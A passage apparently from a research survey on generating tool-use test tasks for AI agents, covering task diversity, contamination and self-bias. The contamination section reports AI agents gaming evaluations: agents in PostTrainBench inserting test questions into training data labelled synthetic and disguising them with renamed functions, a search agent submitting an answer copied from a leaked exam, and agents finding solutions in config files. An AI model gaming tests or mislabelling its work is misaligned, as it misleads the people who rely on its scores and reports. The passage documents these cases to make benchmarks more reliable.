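| Tool-frequency entropy | 0.904 | 0.865 |

The sampler did better on three measures, though only slightly on edit distance, and GPT-6 Luna did better on entropy. The results differ because entropy doesn't depend on the order of the calls. GPT-6 Luna spread its calls a little more evenly over the tools but kept arranging them in the same runs. As an extreme example, a generator that returned the same sequence of all 14 tools a hundred times would have a perfect entropy of 1 but a type-token ratio of 0.01 for runs of two.

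A team that reported only entropy would therefore have preferred direct prompting. The type-token ratio is more relevant for a test of planning, because it reflects the order of calls. But choosing tools at random also gives a high ratio, and most of the resulting sequences are implausible. Keren and colleagues didn't check plausibility in this comparison, so some of the sampler's extra variety may consist of sequences that no customer's request would produce. They also ran the comparison only once and didn't turn the sequences into tasks.

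### Other remedies

The most common remedy is to sample a user's attributes outside the model, but the persona experiments showed that a more detailed persona adds little variety. Having the model find an idea before it considers the requirements may help more. Nguyen, Tschiatschek and Singla (2025), in *Enhancing Diversity of LLM-Generated Educational Tasks*, tried this with beginners' programming exercises. They prompted the model to list unusual ideas about a theme, such as cooking, without thinking about programming, and then to turn one into an exercise on a given concept.

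The Vendi score uses the similarity between every pair of items in a set to estimate how many distinct items the set contains. It is 1 if all the items are identical and equals the size of the set if none are alike. Among 50 exercises, counting only usable ones, the score was about 12 with the two-stage prompt and about 8 with a direct one. Telling the model to think step by step made no significant difference. Three experts who sorted exercises by hand found about 16 distinct usable ones from the two-stage prompt and about 9 from the step-by-step prompt. So even with the better prompt, only about one exercise in three was both distinct and usable, though these exercises had no records or tools that could have made them differ.

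Zhang and colleagues have the model give several answers at once, each with its probability. The version of their prompt printed in *Gacha Decoding* (2026) includes an instruction to sample the answers from the full distribution. A generator could use this method to list ten reasons why Priya might owe Tomas money, and a program could then pick one that isn't the most likely.

*When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) reports that this method produced more varied seeds for agent tests than writing each seed separately, with the largest gains for the most capable generators. Most of the benefit may come from writing a list, which lets the model see its earlier ideas and avoid them, rather than from the probabilities. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compares the method with a plain request for many answers. With 100 answers to simple questions, adding probabilities raised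 the coverage of possible answers from 92.4 to 93.8 percent for a small Llama model but lowered it from 92.8 to 87.2 percent for GPT-4o.

Using several generators should also help, since no single model is best for diversity, according to that paper's title. But a second generator will add less variety if different models tend to give similar answers. None of these experiments measures the effect on a tool-use test.

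The last option is to remove near-duplicates, which makes a test cheaper to run but can't add information. In the example with 50 families of ten and a correlation of 0.5, keeping one task per family would raise the standard error from 4.8 to 6.5 points. If the tasks are cheap to run, it is better to keep them all and correct the error bars. The filter also has to measure the right kind of similarity. A filter that compares words could keep two differently worded versions of the same errand and discard Priya's request to turn down the call, even though that request needs a different tool.

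### Which variety is worth most?

The largest experiment on this question concerns training. *Scaling Laws for Tool-Use Agents via Controllable Environment Synthesis*, published by researchers at Apple in October 2026, describes a pipeline called SynthAPI that generated 458,752 tasks in 64 simulated apps. The researchers trained 849 models on different selections of these tasks. They could reach a given number of tasks by using more apps (and so more tools), writing more requests for each app, or pairing each request with several databases.

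The best mix of apps and databases depended on the number of tasks. With 64 to 512 tasks, models learned most when the tasks covered only eight apps, but from 4,096 tasks upward, using all 64 apps was clearly better. One database per request was best for up to 512 tasks, two for up to 4,096, and four beyond that. More requests for the same app eventually added little, even though 1,024 tasks per app still used only about half of a typical app's tools.

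The researchers then compared two sets of 32,768 tasks. One had 32 apps, 1,024 requests per app and one database per request. The other had 64 apps, 128 requests per app and four databases per request, so it contained a quarter as many different requests. Models trained on the second set did better on all four tests at all three model sizes, by 0.3 to 7 points. The second set also had more irrelevant records in each database, so variety may not explain the whole gain.

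These results show what helps a model learn, which isn't always what makes a good test. If a team's 300 test tasks used only eight apps, the score would describe only those eight apps. Pairing a request with four databases is useful in a test too, because it shows whether an assistant can handle the request whatever the records contain. But the four versions are related, so the error bars have to treat them as one group.

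## How do generated tasks become contaminated?

A task is contaminated if it, or a close copy of it, appeared in the tested model's training data or in a search the model ran during the test. The model's score may then reflect memory rather than how well it handles new requests. Teams often generate tasks partly to avoid this, because a task written today can't be in last year's training data. But a generated task can still repeat an old one, and it may soon appear in training data or search results itself.

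### Four routes

Generated tasks can become contaminated when a language model has memorized a public test and copies its items when asked for new ones. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested four base models (models that have not yet had post-training) for such memorization. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and a test question, then let it keep writing after the answer. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote other questions from the same test, with their answers. It reproduced 96.3 percent of the problems in HumanEval, a programming test, including a typing error from the original. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9.1 percent. *EvoCUA* (2026), which generates training data for computer-use agents, screens its tasks for this kind of copying.

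Copying is even easier when the generator has access to the test, as when a team uses public test tasks as seed examples. In *PostTrainBench* (2026), AI agents train other models. Some agents put test questions into the training data and labeled them synthetic. In one case, Claude Opus 4.6 added `_custom` to the function names but left the logic and test cases unchanged.

The second route is publication. A team that wants others to use its test usually posts the tasks and solutions online, where developers collect training data. Tasks can also leak through everyday use. *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (2026) describes a search of 30,104 messages that supplied a training signal, all sent to a company's assistant. Four contained questions from public tests, which people had typed in while testing the product.

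Generated tasks can also become contaminated when developers train on other data from the same pipeline, tools or databases, even if they never use the test tasks themselves. Dong and colleagues used ToolSpace to make both 34,376 training examples and the harder Pro versions of two tests. All seven models they ran on the Pro versions came from other developers. A model trained on ToolSpace's examples would have had practice on tasks built by the same method. *Preference Leakage* (2025) found a related effect in grading, where a judging model favors models trained on data written by it or a closely related model. A final-state check avoids that bias because code does the grading.

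Finally, an assistant with web access may find the answer during the test. *Search-Time Data Contamination* (Han, Mankikar and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent from the search company Perplexity that worked out its own answer to an exam question, then found a copy of the exam on Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets, and submitted the answer given there instead. Most tests with simulated records don't offer web access, but the answer can still be in the environment. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found that agents had discovered the solution to a hacking task in a configuration file.

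CAISI also points out that an agent can find answers to a test written after the agent's release. Many tests use past events, such as software bugs whose fixes are now online. Tasks that a generator builds from real records carry the same risk.

### The same task under other names

Suppose a training set contains a task in which Kwame Mensah, who runs a bakery, writes, "Settle the rest of Ingrid's oven bill and book the site visit she asked for next Monday." His inbox contains a corrected invoice, a deposit and messages from a second Ingrid. In the test, Priya Raman writes, "Pay Tomas what I still owe him for the lighting, and send him an invite for the call he wants on Thursday."

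| Call | Kwame's task (training) | Priya's task (test) |
|---|---|---|
| `search_email` | "Ingrid" | "Tomas" |
| `list_payments` | Ingrid Dahl | Tomas Novak |
| `list_events` | Monday, June 8 | Thursday, March 12 |
| `send_payment` | Dahl, £615, bakery account | Novak, £280, business account |
| `create_event` | Monday 11:00–12:00, Dahl | Thursday 15:00–16:00, Novak |

The two requests have no two consecutive words in common, and their similarity by the measure Self-Instruct's filter uses is 0.15, so a program that looks for matching text would keep Kwame's task in the training data. A model trained on that task can't reuse the £615, but it has practiced most of what makes Priya's task hard: looking for a corrected invoice, subtracting the deposit and checking which Ingrid sent the bill.

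Comparing meaning instead of words may not help. *Retrieved but not ranked* (2026) tested this on 336 recorded runs of agents doing chores in a simulated household. Given one run, a search program should find others with the same type of chore but a different object. For a run about cleaning a plate, it should find one about cleaning a mug. Three programs that compare texts by meaning succeeded 17.8, 15.3 and 9.3 percent of the time, while a random ranking would succeed 15.3 percent. The programs apparently did poorly because they ranked runs by the objects mentioned.

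A program that compares tool sequences would match Kwame's task with Priya's, but it would also match many tasks that have little else in common. Many of the sequences in the older airline tasks are short, so any large training set for airline assistants would probably include some of them by chance.

### When is practice contamination?

Few people would object to an assistant that has learned what arguments `send_payment` takes. A company that deploys an assistant may well train it on the company's own tools first. Memorizing that the answer to Priya's task is £280 is clearly different, but there is a lot of ground in between:

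| Seen in training | What the model can reuse | What success still shows |
|---|---|---|
| Priya's task and solution | The amount and the time | Almost nothing |
| Kwame's task and solution | The plan and the traps | It can apply a known plan to new records |
| Other tasks with the same tools | Argument names, error messages | It can plan new tasks with familiar tools |
| Tasks with other tools | General habits | It can work with unfamiliar tools |

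People disagree about the middle rows because they use scores for different purposes. A bakery choosing an assistant for its own software benefits if the model has practiced with that software, but a researcher testing whether a model can handle unfamiliar tools has to exclude such practice.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* distinguishes "benchleaking", training on the test items themselves, from "benchmaxxing", tuning a model to a test without using those items, for example by generating similar tasks. By this definition, Kwame's task is benchmaxxing. *DatalogBench* (2026), a test of writing database queries, treats knowing the general form of the solution to a standard problem as ordinary competence, and argues that a test that penalized this would measure the wrong thing. It also acknowledges that its scan for copied material can't rule out that a model remembered a solution and changed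 the names.

Some tests include practice tasks on purpose. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces When2Tool, which tests whether a model can tell when it needs a tool. Its 1,080 training tasks and 2,700 test tasks come from the same 18 environments. The easy knowledge questions ask for common facts, such as the capital of France, while the hard ones ask about invented people and events, which no model can know about without a tool. The team used training tasks to fit a simple classifier that predicts from a model's internal activity whether it needs a tool. The separate test tasks are a fair check of that classifier.

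Publishing the When2Tool tasks could make their "hard" labels wrong. If a future model learns the invented facts in training, it will no longer need the tool for those questions.

### What researchers have measured

The closest measurement for function calling comes from *Magnet* (2025), which generated training conversations using the functions behind the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a public test. It then compared sequences of function calls in the training data and the test. Only 0.3 percent of the test's basic multi-turn tasks had an exact match in the training data, and none of the harder ones did. The overlap for pairs of calls was 5.3 percent.

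This low overlap rules out wholesale copying of plans, but the model was still trained with the test's own functions. Its average multi-turn score was 37.5 with the full training set and 20.5 when the researchers left out data made with functions from another source. This comparison shows that the outside functions helped, but measuring how much the test's own functions helped would require leaving those out instead.

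Further evidence comes from coding agents. MaxxBench takes 89 tasks from the programming test DeepSWE, makes changes such as requiring lowercase file names, and updates the solutions and checks to match. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* repeated the comparison between the original and changed tasks. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's score fell from 75.8 to 62.5 percent, and Kimi-K3.1-Pro's fell from 83.8 to 68.0 percent. Familiarity with the originals is a plausible cause, but the changes may also have made the tasks harder. Testing a model that had never seen the originals would provide a baseline for any added difficulty.

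The same researchers looked for signs that agents knew the hidden tests in Terminal-Bench 4.0, where agents work by typing commands. A judging model checked whether an agent mentioned requirements that appear only in those tests. Kimi-K3.1-Pro did so on 9 of 63 tasks and its predecessor, Kimi-K3, on one. When the researchers wrote the start of each model's reasoning to make it list its instructions, the counts were 34 and 6 of 66 tasks. In one case, Kimi-K3.1-Pro gave the exact vocal ranges that a hidden test requires for a Bach-style chorale, though a model could guess those from music textbooks. Schaeffer and Räuker's original investigation has stronger evidence. They edited tasks to contradict a hidden rule, and Kimi K3.1 kept following the hidden rule.

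Memorized test items can change a ranking. The researchers rescored the four base models on 20 tests, marking as wrong every item a model had reproduced. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base fell from 85.2 to 68.6 percent, and from first place to last. The drop overstates the effect of the items it reproduced, since it might have answered some of them correctly without memorizing them, but other memorized items may have gone undetected. The tests consist of questions and short programming tasks, and don't involve tools.

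Searching has smaller measured effects. Han and colleagues found that three Perplexity agents retrieved a copy of the test from Hugging Face for about 3.4 percent of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam. Blocking the site lowered accuracy on the affected questions by about 15 percent, so it changed the overall score by half a point at most. Restricting the search to pages older than the exam generally lowered scores too, which suggests that other sites held answers.

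*Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied six sets of medical questions. On the worst affected, MedMCQA, the main agent found the answer online for nearly a quarter of the questions. It answered about 97.5 percent correctly when it found the answer without the question's source text, compared with 84.4 percent when its searches only turned up sites that host test questions. The gap may partly reflect easier questions, since widely copied questions tend to come from older tests and standard exams. The team estimates that contamination inflated scores by at most 4 percent.

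Successful searches for answers were rarer in other tests. In 40 hacking tasks, CAISI found three by GPT-5 and one by OpenAI's o3, though it warns that its detection tool may have missed some. Anthropic checked Claude Opus 4.6's results on BrowseComp, a test of web search, for leaked answers and reran 11 problems with the leaks blocked. The model still solved eight, and its overall score fell from 86.81 to 86.57 percent.

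There is little direct evidence about contamination in tool-use tests with simulated records. None of these studies measures how much a model's score on such a test rises after it trains on tasks from the same generator. *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (2026) suggests a way to check for contamination through a generator. The researchers trained a model on generated physics problems and tested it on two sets adapted from public sources and one private set. If the generator had passed on memorized public problems, the model should have improved most on the public sets. With reinforcement learning, it gained 5.6 and 5.9 points on the public sets and 5.7 on the private one, so the results show no sign of a leak.

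### Defenses

Keeping tasks private prevents contamination through publication and web search. CAISI, for example, adds private tasks to its copy of a public hacking test. But outsiders can't check private tasks for errors, and it was outsiders who found broken tasks in τ-bench. Privacy also doesn't prevent contamination from training data made by the same pipeline. Private tasks may still reach the developer of a tested model if the testing team runs the model on the developer's servers.

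Dated releases let a team test a model on tasks written after its training ended. *EvoBrowseComp* (2026) does this for web search, with questions that its developers can keep renewing from recent information. *SHELF* (2026), a generated test of library cataloging, claims only that timing protects against direct overlap, and calls synthetic generation a weaker guard against contamination than people often assume. Priya's task isn't new to a model that has trained on Kwame's, even if hers has a later date.

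A marker string is a long random code that a team puts in every file of a test. Developers can then remove any document that contains the code from their training data, and a model that can complete the code was probably trained on the files. Filtering works only if developers choose to do it and people who copy the tasks keep the code. A generator that rewrites a task will usually leave the code out.

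Developers can also search their training data for the tasks themselves. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which describes a family of open models, reports a search for any run of eight words or word pieces that also appears in a test. No source had matches in more than 0.026 percent of its documents, though the paper acknowledges that the search misses paraphrased and translated items. Low counts like these suggest that little text was copied directly, but they are weak evidence against structural copies.

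Pipelines for agent training compare more than single runs of words, but in different ways:

| Pipeline | What it compares with the tests | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) | Task descriptions, by wording and meaning | No contamination found in 1,535 tasks |
| *AssetForge* (2026) | Requests, plus starting records, checks and record numbers | No overlap between two sets of 6,000 examples and 600 AutomationBench tasks |
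| ToolSpace | Tasks, tool sequences and starting records | Excludes any collected run that overlaps in one of the three |

Of the three rules, only ToolSpace's targets tool sequences, so it could catch Kwame's task. How much it catches depends on what counts as overlap. If only identical sequences count, a copy with one extra lookup would pass, but if shared pairs of calls count, the rule would exclude much ordinary practice. Dong and colleagues apply the rule to the recorded runs from which they build their tool graph, before they generate any tasks, so a random walk on the graph could still combine permitted pieces into a sequence that appears in a test.

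### Drawing the tasks again

A team can also replace the tasks, or parts of them, for each test. *ComplexMCP* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) does this with a random seed. Its test has more than 300 tools, about half of them in seven simulated applications for activities such as chat, shopping and stock trading. A program uses the seed to draw the starting records from a large pool that language models wrote in advance. The seed also determines which tool calls fail unexpectedly. Changing the seed produces new users, messages and permissions.

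The 47 instructions don't change, however. People wrote them, along with reference solutions that run to more than 60 calls. Redrawing the records prevents a model from passing with memorized final answers, but a model could still learn the 47 plans. New permissions or failures may require a few different steps, which makes a memorized plan less reliable.

When2Tool's published tasks are a fixed set. A program that generates tasks can produce the same set every time if its random seeds are fixed. Every assistant then takes the same test, but anyone with the code and the seeds can generate that test in advance.

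*Towards Reliable Benchmarking* (Maekawa, Hassell and colleagues, 2025) replaces everything in the task, including the tools. Its program, FuncBenchGen, draws a graph of functions that depend on one another and gives them meaningless names such as `func_yep`. The assistant gets some starting values and must work out which functions to call, and in which order, to obtain a target value. Each function returns the right number only if it receives the right inputs. No model can have memorized these tasks, though a developer could still train a model on other tasks from the same program. The tasks have no customers, policies or misleading emails, so they test only part of what an assistant does.

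Some evidence suggests that new problems are harder for models to recall. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) had three leading models guess missing parts of test problems. The models succeeded much less often on newly generated problems than on those from public tests. The experiment used the text of machine learning and finance problems, not plans for using tools.

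### Comparing scores from different sets

Regenerating tasks makes scores harder to compare. If an assistant scores 60 percent on last year's tasks and 50 percent on this year's, it may have memorized some of last year's tasks, or this year's may be harder. Keren and colleagues generated new tasks using τ²-bench's existing tools and policies, and scores fell sharply. Because the new tasks were harder by design, the drop is not evidence that the older tasks were contaminated.

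Even repairing a task can change its difficulty a lot. *Benchmarks as Software* reports that after a revision of Terminal-Bench, the pass rate rose from 5.0 to 69.2 percent on one repaired task and from 5.0 to 80.0 percent on another. On a third, it fell from 53.3 to 36.7 percent because the old check had accepted wrong answers. *Accelerate Bench* (2026), a test of making programs faster, doesn't compare scores across its two versions. The second version changed the instructions, the checks, the platform, and some of the models' settings.

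FuncBenchGen makes it easier to hold difficulty constant because a team can fix the number of required functions, the depth of their dependencies, and the number and type of irrelevant functions. GPT-5's success rate fell from 72.5 percent on tasks with five required functions to 38.2 percent with ten and 15.0 percent with 20. For tasks with customers and records, no such list of settings fully determines difficulty, and even BeTaL's automatic tuning only gets close to a chosen success rate.

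A more practical solution is to run both sets on several older models whose training ended before either set existed. If they all score about 10 points lower on the new tasks, those tasks are probably harder. If they score the same on both sets but a newer model scores 10 points lower on the new tasks, contamination of the old set is a likely explanation.

The sets must also be large enough. Suppose a team draws two separate sets of *n* tasks from an unchanged generator, and the true success rates on them are $p_1$ and $p_2$. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, at the usual 5 percent significance level, it needs about

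$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

independent tasks in each set, with one attempt at each. If the team instead runs the same tasks twice, or an original and an altered version of each, it can compare results task by task. The bracket then becomes $d - (p_1 - p_2)^2$, where *d* is the share of tasks whose result changes between the two runs. For a 5-point change:

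| Comparison | Tasks needed |
|---|---|
| Separate sets, 50% and 45% | 1,560 in each |
| Separate sets, 70% and 65% | 1,370 in each |
| Separate sets, 90% and 85% | 680 in each |
| Matched tasks, 20% of results change | 620 |
| Matched tasks, 10% of results change | 310 |

With two separate sets of 300 tasks, the size of AutomationBench Pro, a team can reliably detect only changes of about 11 points or more when scores are near 50 percent. At Keren and colleagues' cost per task, 1,560 tasks would cost about $3,900 to generate, plus the cost of running them. If the tasks came in families of ten with a correlation of 0.5, the team would need nearly 8,600 in each set. A larger set reduces only the effect of chance. If the generator has changed and now writes harder tasks, adding more tasks won't remove the difference in difficulty.

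## Do scores on generated tasks hold for human-written tasks and real users?

Suppose one assistant solves 60 percent of a set of generated tasks and a rival solves 50 percent. Someone choosing between them might draw any of three conclusions:

- The assistant would also solve about 60 percent of similar tasks written by people.
- It would beat its rival on those tasks, whatever the exact scores.
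- It would succeed with about 60 percent of real customers.

Any of these can be wrong while another is right. If every assistant scores 20 points higher on generated tasks than on human-written ones, the scores are misleading but the ranking is correct. An assistant might also do equally well on generated and human-written tasks in simulation and still fail with real customers.

Most studies that compare generated and human-written tests cover reading, mathematics, general knowledge or translation, where a model only has to write text. The studies with real people involve tools, but they use τ-bench's human-written tasks. None of these studies tests whether scores on generated tool-use tasks predict success with people.

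### Are generated tasks as hard?

Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025), in *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, had GPT-4-Turbo recreate two human-written reading tests. DROP requires counting, comparing or adding quantities in a passage. CondaQA tests whether a model understands negation. In one CondaQA passage, a fire destroys most of what a man owns but not his guitar or car, and the question is whether he could use the guitar afterward. In an edited version, the guitar burns too, so the answer changes.

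GPT-4-Turbo did poorly with instructions meant for human writers, so the team revised its prompts over several rounds. In the final version the model wrote eight questions per passage, and a filter kept the first suitable one. About 73 percent of the resulting CondaQA questions and 89 percent of the DROP questions were valid. The team removed the invalid ones, along with any question on which fewer than two of three human readers agreed. It then tested five models on the rest and on the human-written versions (scores out of 100):

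| Model | DROP, human-written → generated | CondaQA, human-written → generated |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 74.3 → 90.9 | 72.4 → 83.1 |
| GPT-4o | 61.7 → 84.8 | 69.8 → 84.1 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 59.3 → 81.8 | 76.7 → 79.7 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 57.9 → 75.8 | 70.7 → 76.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 50.5 → 74.6 | 81.0 → 81.4 |

All five models did better on the generated questions than on the human-written ones, by 17 to 24 points on DROP and by up to 14 points on CondaQA. However, Llama-3.3-70B did worse on the generated sets under a stricter CondaQA measure, which requires the right answer for a passage and all three of its edited versions. It scored 36 percent on those sets and 51 percent on the human-written ones.

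Expert review would not have revealed that the generated questions were easier. Gill and colleagues showed 16 language researchers pairs of questions, one human-written and one generated, in random order. The researchers judged 64.5 percent of the generated CondaQA questions valid, compared with 58.1 percent of the human-written ones. For DROP, the figures were 81 and 78 percent. The team suggests that the model followed the guidelines more closely and wrote simpler material, while people interpreted the guidelines more freely.

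Selection may explain part of the gap on DROP. DROP's question writers had to produce questions that an older model, BiDAF, couldn't answer, but Gill and colleagues didn't require this of GPT-4-Turbo.

Results from tool use fit that explanation. Generated tasks that were not deliberately hardened were easier than human-written ones in AutoGym's comparison and on AppWorld, while Keren and colleagues' hardened airline, shop and telecom tasks were harder. How a team selects and revises its tasks therefore seems to affect difficulty more than who wrote the first draft.

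### Do they put models in the same order?

A test can be too easy and still rank models correctly. The five models finish in exactly the same order on both versions of DROP. On CondaQA, GPT-4o moves from last place to first, and Llama-3.3-70B from first to third. Spearman's rank correlation puts a number on such changes:

$$r_s = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Here *n* is the number of models and *d* is the number of places each model moves. The correlation is 1 if the two orders are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. It is 1 for DROP. On CondaQA the models move by 4, 2, 2, 1 and 1 places, so the squares add up to 26 and the correlation is 1 − 156/120, or −0.3. The percentages suggest there were only about 60 generated CondaQA questions, which would give each score a standard error of about 5 points, so chance may explain some of the change in order.

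Majurski and Matuszek (2025), in *Grounding Generative Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora*, compared many more question writers. They took 12 existing question-answering sets, drew 100 passages from each, and had 13 models write new questions about those passages. They then checked whether the new questions ranked models in the same order as the human-written ones. These are some of the rank correlations:

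| Question writer | Multiple choice | Open-ended |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Maverick | 0.92 | 0.68 |
| Five models combined | 0.91 | 0.61 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.89 | 0.48 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.80 | 0.43 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.75 | 0.46 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.25 | 0.42 |

With 13 models, a correlation of 0.91 means a model typically moves one or two places between the two rankings, and 0.61 means it moves about three. A correlation of 0.91 is high enough to separate strong models from weak ones, but a buyer choosing among the top three could still pick the wrong one.

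A more capable model doesn't necessarily write a better test. The small Llama-3.1-8B did better than GPT-4.1 in both columns. GPT-4.1-mini wrote multiple-choice questions so easy that every model scored near 100 percent, so the scores barely separated the models. Majurski and Matuszek suspect that some models include so much detail in a question that it helps the tested model find the answer. But in Gill and colleagues' experiment, the human-written CondaQA questions were longer and harder, so length alone doesn't reliably indicate difficulty.

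The correlations may slightly overstate how well the two sets of scores agree. Llama-4-Maverick, which wrote the best multiple-choice questions, had also reworded most of the human-written questions to make sense without the passage and written wrong options for them. Majurski and Matuszek report that using other models for this step made little difference. The tested models also ranged from a few billion parameters to GPT-4.1, and such a mixed group is easier to rank than several leading models. Majurski and Matuszek say that their method isn't yet suitable for the most capable models.

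They also had gpt-oss-120b write questions from textbooks in six subjects and compared the results with the same subjects in MMLU-Pro, a human-curated test. The rank correlation was 0.83, even though the two sets of questions covered different topics within each subject. The researchers read 120 of the generated questions and found that 111 were well formed and had the correct answer.

### Do models do better on their own tests?

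Rankings can also go wrong through self-bias, the advantage that a model has on a test it generated itself. Raw scores can't reveal this advantage because the model's own test may simply be easier. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SILENCER*, therefore divide a model's score by the average score of several reference models on the same test. If $a(M,T)$ is the accuracy of model *M* on test *T*, and there are *K* reference models, then

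$$R(M \mid T) = \frac{a(M,T)}{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} a(M_k,T)}, \qquad B(M) = R(M \mid T_M) - R(M \mid T_{\text{human}}).$$

$T_M$ is the test that the model wrote, $T_{\text{human}}$ is a human-written test of the same skill, and $B(M)$ is the self-bias.

Suppose a model scores 66 percent on its own test, where the reference models average 60 percent. On the human-written test, both the model and the reference average score 50 percent. Dividing the model's score by the reference average gives relative scores of 1.10 and 1.00, so its self-bias is 0.10. Most of the 16-point difference between its raw scores arises because its own test is easier.

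Across seven models, the average self-bias was 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding. If the reference models averaged 50 percent, this would be worth about 5 and 3 points. Yuan and colleagues then measured three possible causes separately:

| Cause | Test used to isolate it | Mathematics | Language understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer keys | Human-written questions with the model's own answers as the key | 0.092 | 0.055 |
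| Choice of subject | The model's questions, reworded and answered by o3-mini | 0.025 | 0.008 |
| Wording | Human-written questions, reworded by the model | 0.021 | 0.006 |

Wrong answer keys account for 67 percent of the three effects combined in mathematics and 80 percent in language understanding. A model that makes a mistake when it writes the key will often make the same mistake when it takes the test and get credit for it, while a better model that answers correctly loses the point.

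The SILENCER method reduces self-bias by using several generators, which pool topic ideas, reword one another's questions, and compare answers before choosing the answer key. A program then merges their tests, giving more weight to those whose results agree with the merged test. On average, self-bias fell from 0.113 to 0.009, and the correlation between models' scores on the generated and human-written tests rose from 0.655 to 0.833. The method uses about 30 percent more tokens.

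Correcting the answer keys did surprisingly little to reduce self-bias. In mathematics, it lowered self-bias only from 0.121 to 0.111, probably because it missed most of the errors. The share of correct keys rose only from 87.7 to 89.2 percent. Adding the pooled topics and the rewording lowered self-bias to 0.100, merging the tests lowered it to 0.022, and the weighting lowered it to 0.014. Merging works even when the errors remain, because each model wrote only a fraction of the merged test.

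Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, found self-bias in translation, where there was no answer key to get wrong. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each wrote 200 texts in each of four languages, including Bemba and Aymara. Each model then judged all three models' translations into English, and each ranked its own translations first. Xu and colleagues measure the bias as the number of places by which a model ranks itself higher than the other two rank it:

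| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model writes the texts and judges the translations | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.55 |
| Model writes the texts, a separate program judges | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.09 |

Models had some advantage on texts they wrote, even when they didn't judge the results. This is probably because each model's writing has its own quirks, such as repeated phrases, in languages it handles poorly, and the model translates text with those quirks better than other models do. Keeping only the most varied quarter of the texts reduced the bias. When the models wrote in English and translated into Bemba or Aymara, the bias was at most 0.15 places in either direction. But in a separate experiment with English chat prompts, GPT-4.1 still ranked itself about 0.2 places higher than the other models ranked it.

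### Does an executable check remove self-bias?

A final-state check removes any bias in grading, but a tool-use test still relies on a reference solution, which can be wrong.

Suppose the model that writes Priya Raman's task overlooks the £150 deposit, so its reference solution pays Tomas Novak £430. The payment goes through and the check accepts it. When the same model takes the test as an assistant, it may well overlook the deposit again and pass, while an assistant that correctly pays £280 fails. Running the reference solution should make wrong answer keys rarer, but it doesn't catch misreadings like this one, which a model is likely to repeat.

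The available tool-use scores show no clear advantage for the model that wrote the tasks. Gemini-3-Flash wrote TASTE's base tasks. When it also played the user, its scores as an assistant fell further than any other assistant's in all three domains. Yuan and colleagues' formula, applied to those scores with all six assistants as the reference models, gives a self-bias of −0.29 for the airline, −0.27 for the shop and −0.36 for the telephone company. With GPT-5.2 as the user and five assistants, the figures are +0.21, −0.22 and −0.21, respectively.

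This is weak evidence that self-bias is absent. Gemini-3-Pro made the tasks harder, possibly in ways that are especially difficult for Gemini models. The older human-written tasks were also public, so Gemini-3-Flash may have scored unusually well on them because they were in its training data. Yuan and colleagues found that this kind of contamination can make a model's self-bias look negative. A better experiment would have several models generate tasks by the same method, then test each model on the others' tasks.

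### Simulated users and real people

Scores can also mislead because a language model plays the customer. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) ran τ-bench's 165 airline and shop tasks with people in that role. The 451 participants read a task's brief and then chatted with an assistant based on GPT-5.2. Three separate groups covered all the tasks. The researchers also ran the same assistant on the same tasks with 31 simulated users.

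The assistant succeeded 63.6 percent of the time with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose models playing the user, succeeding as much as 77.8 percent of the time. It succeeded less often with four models trained specifically to imitate users or human conversation than it did with people, but Zhou and colleagues attribute this to those models' trouble following the briefs.

One task shows why simulated users can be easier to serve. The customer, Daiki Johnson, wants to return an air purifier. When the assistant asked for his name and postcode, the person playing him typed just those and gave further details only when asked. The conversation took eight turns. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, replied in full sentences, said without being asked that it didn't remember the order number, and finished in three turns. Overall, 29 percent of people's messages had three words or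 fewer, compared with 1 percent of GPT-4o's.

To compare simulators, Zhou and colleagues score each feature of a simulated user's behavior by

$$\frac{2\min(m,h)}{m+h} \times 100,$$

where *m* is the simulator's figure and *h* is the figure for people. GPT-4o used a polite phrase in 49.0 percent of its messages and people did in 15.3 percent, so its score for politeness is 2 × 15.3 / 64.3 × 100, or about 48. The team's overall index averages four groups of such scores with two other measures, which are how closely the assistant's success rates match those with people and how closely the simulator's ratings of the assistant match people's ratings. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. Comparing one group of people with another gave 92.7. More capable models were not reliably better simulators.

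The index covers users' manners as well as task results, and a simulated user who is too polite may not affect a test much. On success rates alone, some simulators are closer to people. Zhou and colleagues sorted the tasks by difficulty and measured the average gap in success between simulated users and people at each level. The gap was 17.2 points for GPT-5.1 but 9.6 for GPT-4o, only slightly more than the 8.1 points between different groups of people.

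Telling a model to act as a more difficult user may not make it more realistic. In a trial on 50 tasks, GPT-5-mini was told to reveal facts gradually, express doubt, push back and show frustration. It became less polite, and so closer to real people, but also far more hesitant than they were. The gap in success rates grew from 18 to 29 points.

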